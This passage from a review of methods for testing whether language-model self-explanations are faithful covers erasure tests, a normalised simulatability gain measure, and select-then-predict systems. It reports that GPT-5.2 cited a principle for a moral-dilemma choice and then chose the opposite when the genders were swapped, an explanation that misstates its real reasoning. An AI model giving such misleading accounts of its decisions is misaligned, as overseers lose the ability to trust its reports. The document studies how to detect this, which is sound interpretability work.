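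The training transferred poorly to another kind of influence, hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Llama's correlation on these hints was 0.18, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Before training, Cheah and colleagues also recorded which words mattered to the models' decisions, and they did not update this record. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the decisions shifting to fit the old record.

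### Predicting the model's other answers

Instead of altering words, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and a real patient who differs in at most two features. It guesses the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictor's accuracy is A₀ without explanations and A₁ with them, the score is

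$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations misled the predictor.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy, with NSG scores between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations helped more than the long reasoning written before the answer.

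A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The average NSG for each family fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's computation. Different models may use similar criteria, which would make the substitutes partly accurate, but the test cannot distinguish this from the benefit of general knowledge about heart disease.

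The gain also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the answer to change, and explanations partly corrected this bias. Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and by about 5 for the two stronger ones. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern on yes/no questions, with average gains of about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Human participants also predicted better with explanations. The gains varied with how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions, so NSG scores from different test sets may not be comparable.

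Averages also hide bad explanations. For the ten models with reported rates, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases even when they had the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

### What each test would miss

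An erasure test could not have checked that explanation, because the principle is not a word in the text that can be deleted. An explanation that describes a combination of words can also do well on a predictive test. For the small classifier, an observer told that "either 'superb' or 'brilliant' is enough" could predict the label when one of them is missing. In an erasure test, deleting "superb" alone leaves the label unchanged, which makes the same explanation look wrong. The predictive test also needs only the classifier's labels, and it uses ordinary texts instead of texts with words deleted.

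However, the predictive test can pass an explanation that gives the wrong cause. Suppose a model labels reviews by the reviewer's name, and a reviewer who likes everything also uses the most praise. An explanation that mentions only the praise would predict the model's labels on most real reviews. Deleting the praise would expose the error, because the label would stay the same. The predictive test would catch the error only if the related reviews included praise from someone else.

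The predictive test can also fail a faithful explanation because the predictor misunderstands it. Another limitation is that the test needs related inputs. These are easy to find in tables of patients, where two records can differ only in age. Two real film reviews almost never differ in just one respect, so a tester would have to write or generate the variants, and the result would depend on how good they were.

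### Keeping the explanation outside the language model

Some recent systems do not rely on the language model to explain itself. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a select-then-predict design. A small network selects sentences that mention warning signs from a list written by experts, such as injection equipment at the scene. A language model then predicts whether the death was an overdose. The table gives its F1, averaged over the two labels.

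| Predictor | Full report | Selected sentences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.831 |

The selector was trained to recognise the warning signs, not to predict overdoses, so training did not reward it for encoding the label in its choice of sentences. This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion of a selector with no access to the task. The exclusion guarantee holds when the predictor sees only the selected sentences, which lowers the score by 0.033 for Llama and hardly at all for Qwen. But Gupta and colleagues recommend giving the predictor both the selected sentences and the full report, which scored best. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the predictor can use any sentence in the report.

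*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) predicts whether clinical trials will finish, using named concepts found in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. A second language model checked each name by using it to pick out the passages that activated the concept, and only 1,772 of 11,082 names passed. A linear model adds up the weights of the concepts present in a trial's plan, so its explanation is an exact sum, as in a concept bottleneck. Shen deleted the passages cited in each explanation and compared the effect with deleting random passages. On this test, the linear model's explanations did better than those that larger language models gave for their own answers, as expected, since the cited concepts are the linear model's only inputs.

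The linear model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two labels) was 65.2%, compared with 61.0% for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When DeepSeek also received the detected concepts and their past association with the outcome, it reached 71.2%. Reversing those associations lowered its accuracy to 18.2 points below its unaided score, so it was using them. But the final label then came from DeepSeek, which had also read the whole plan, so the exact sum that explains the linear model's prediction does not explain that label.
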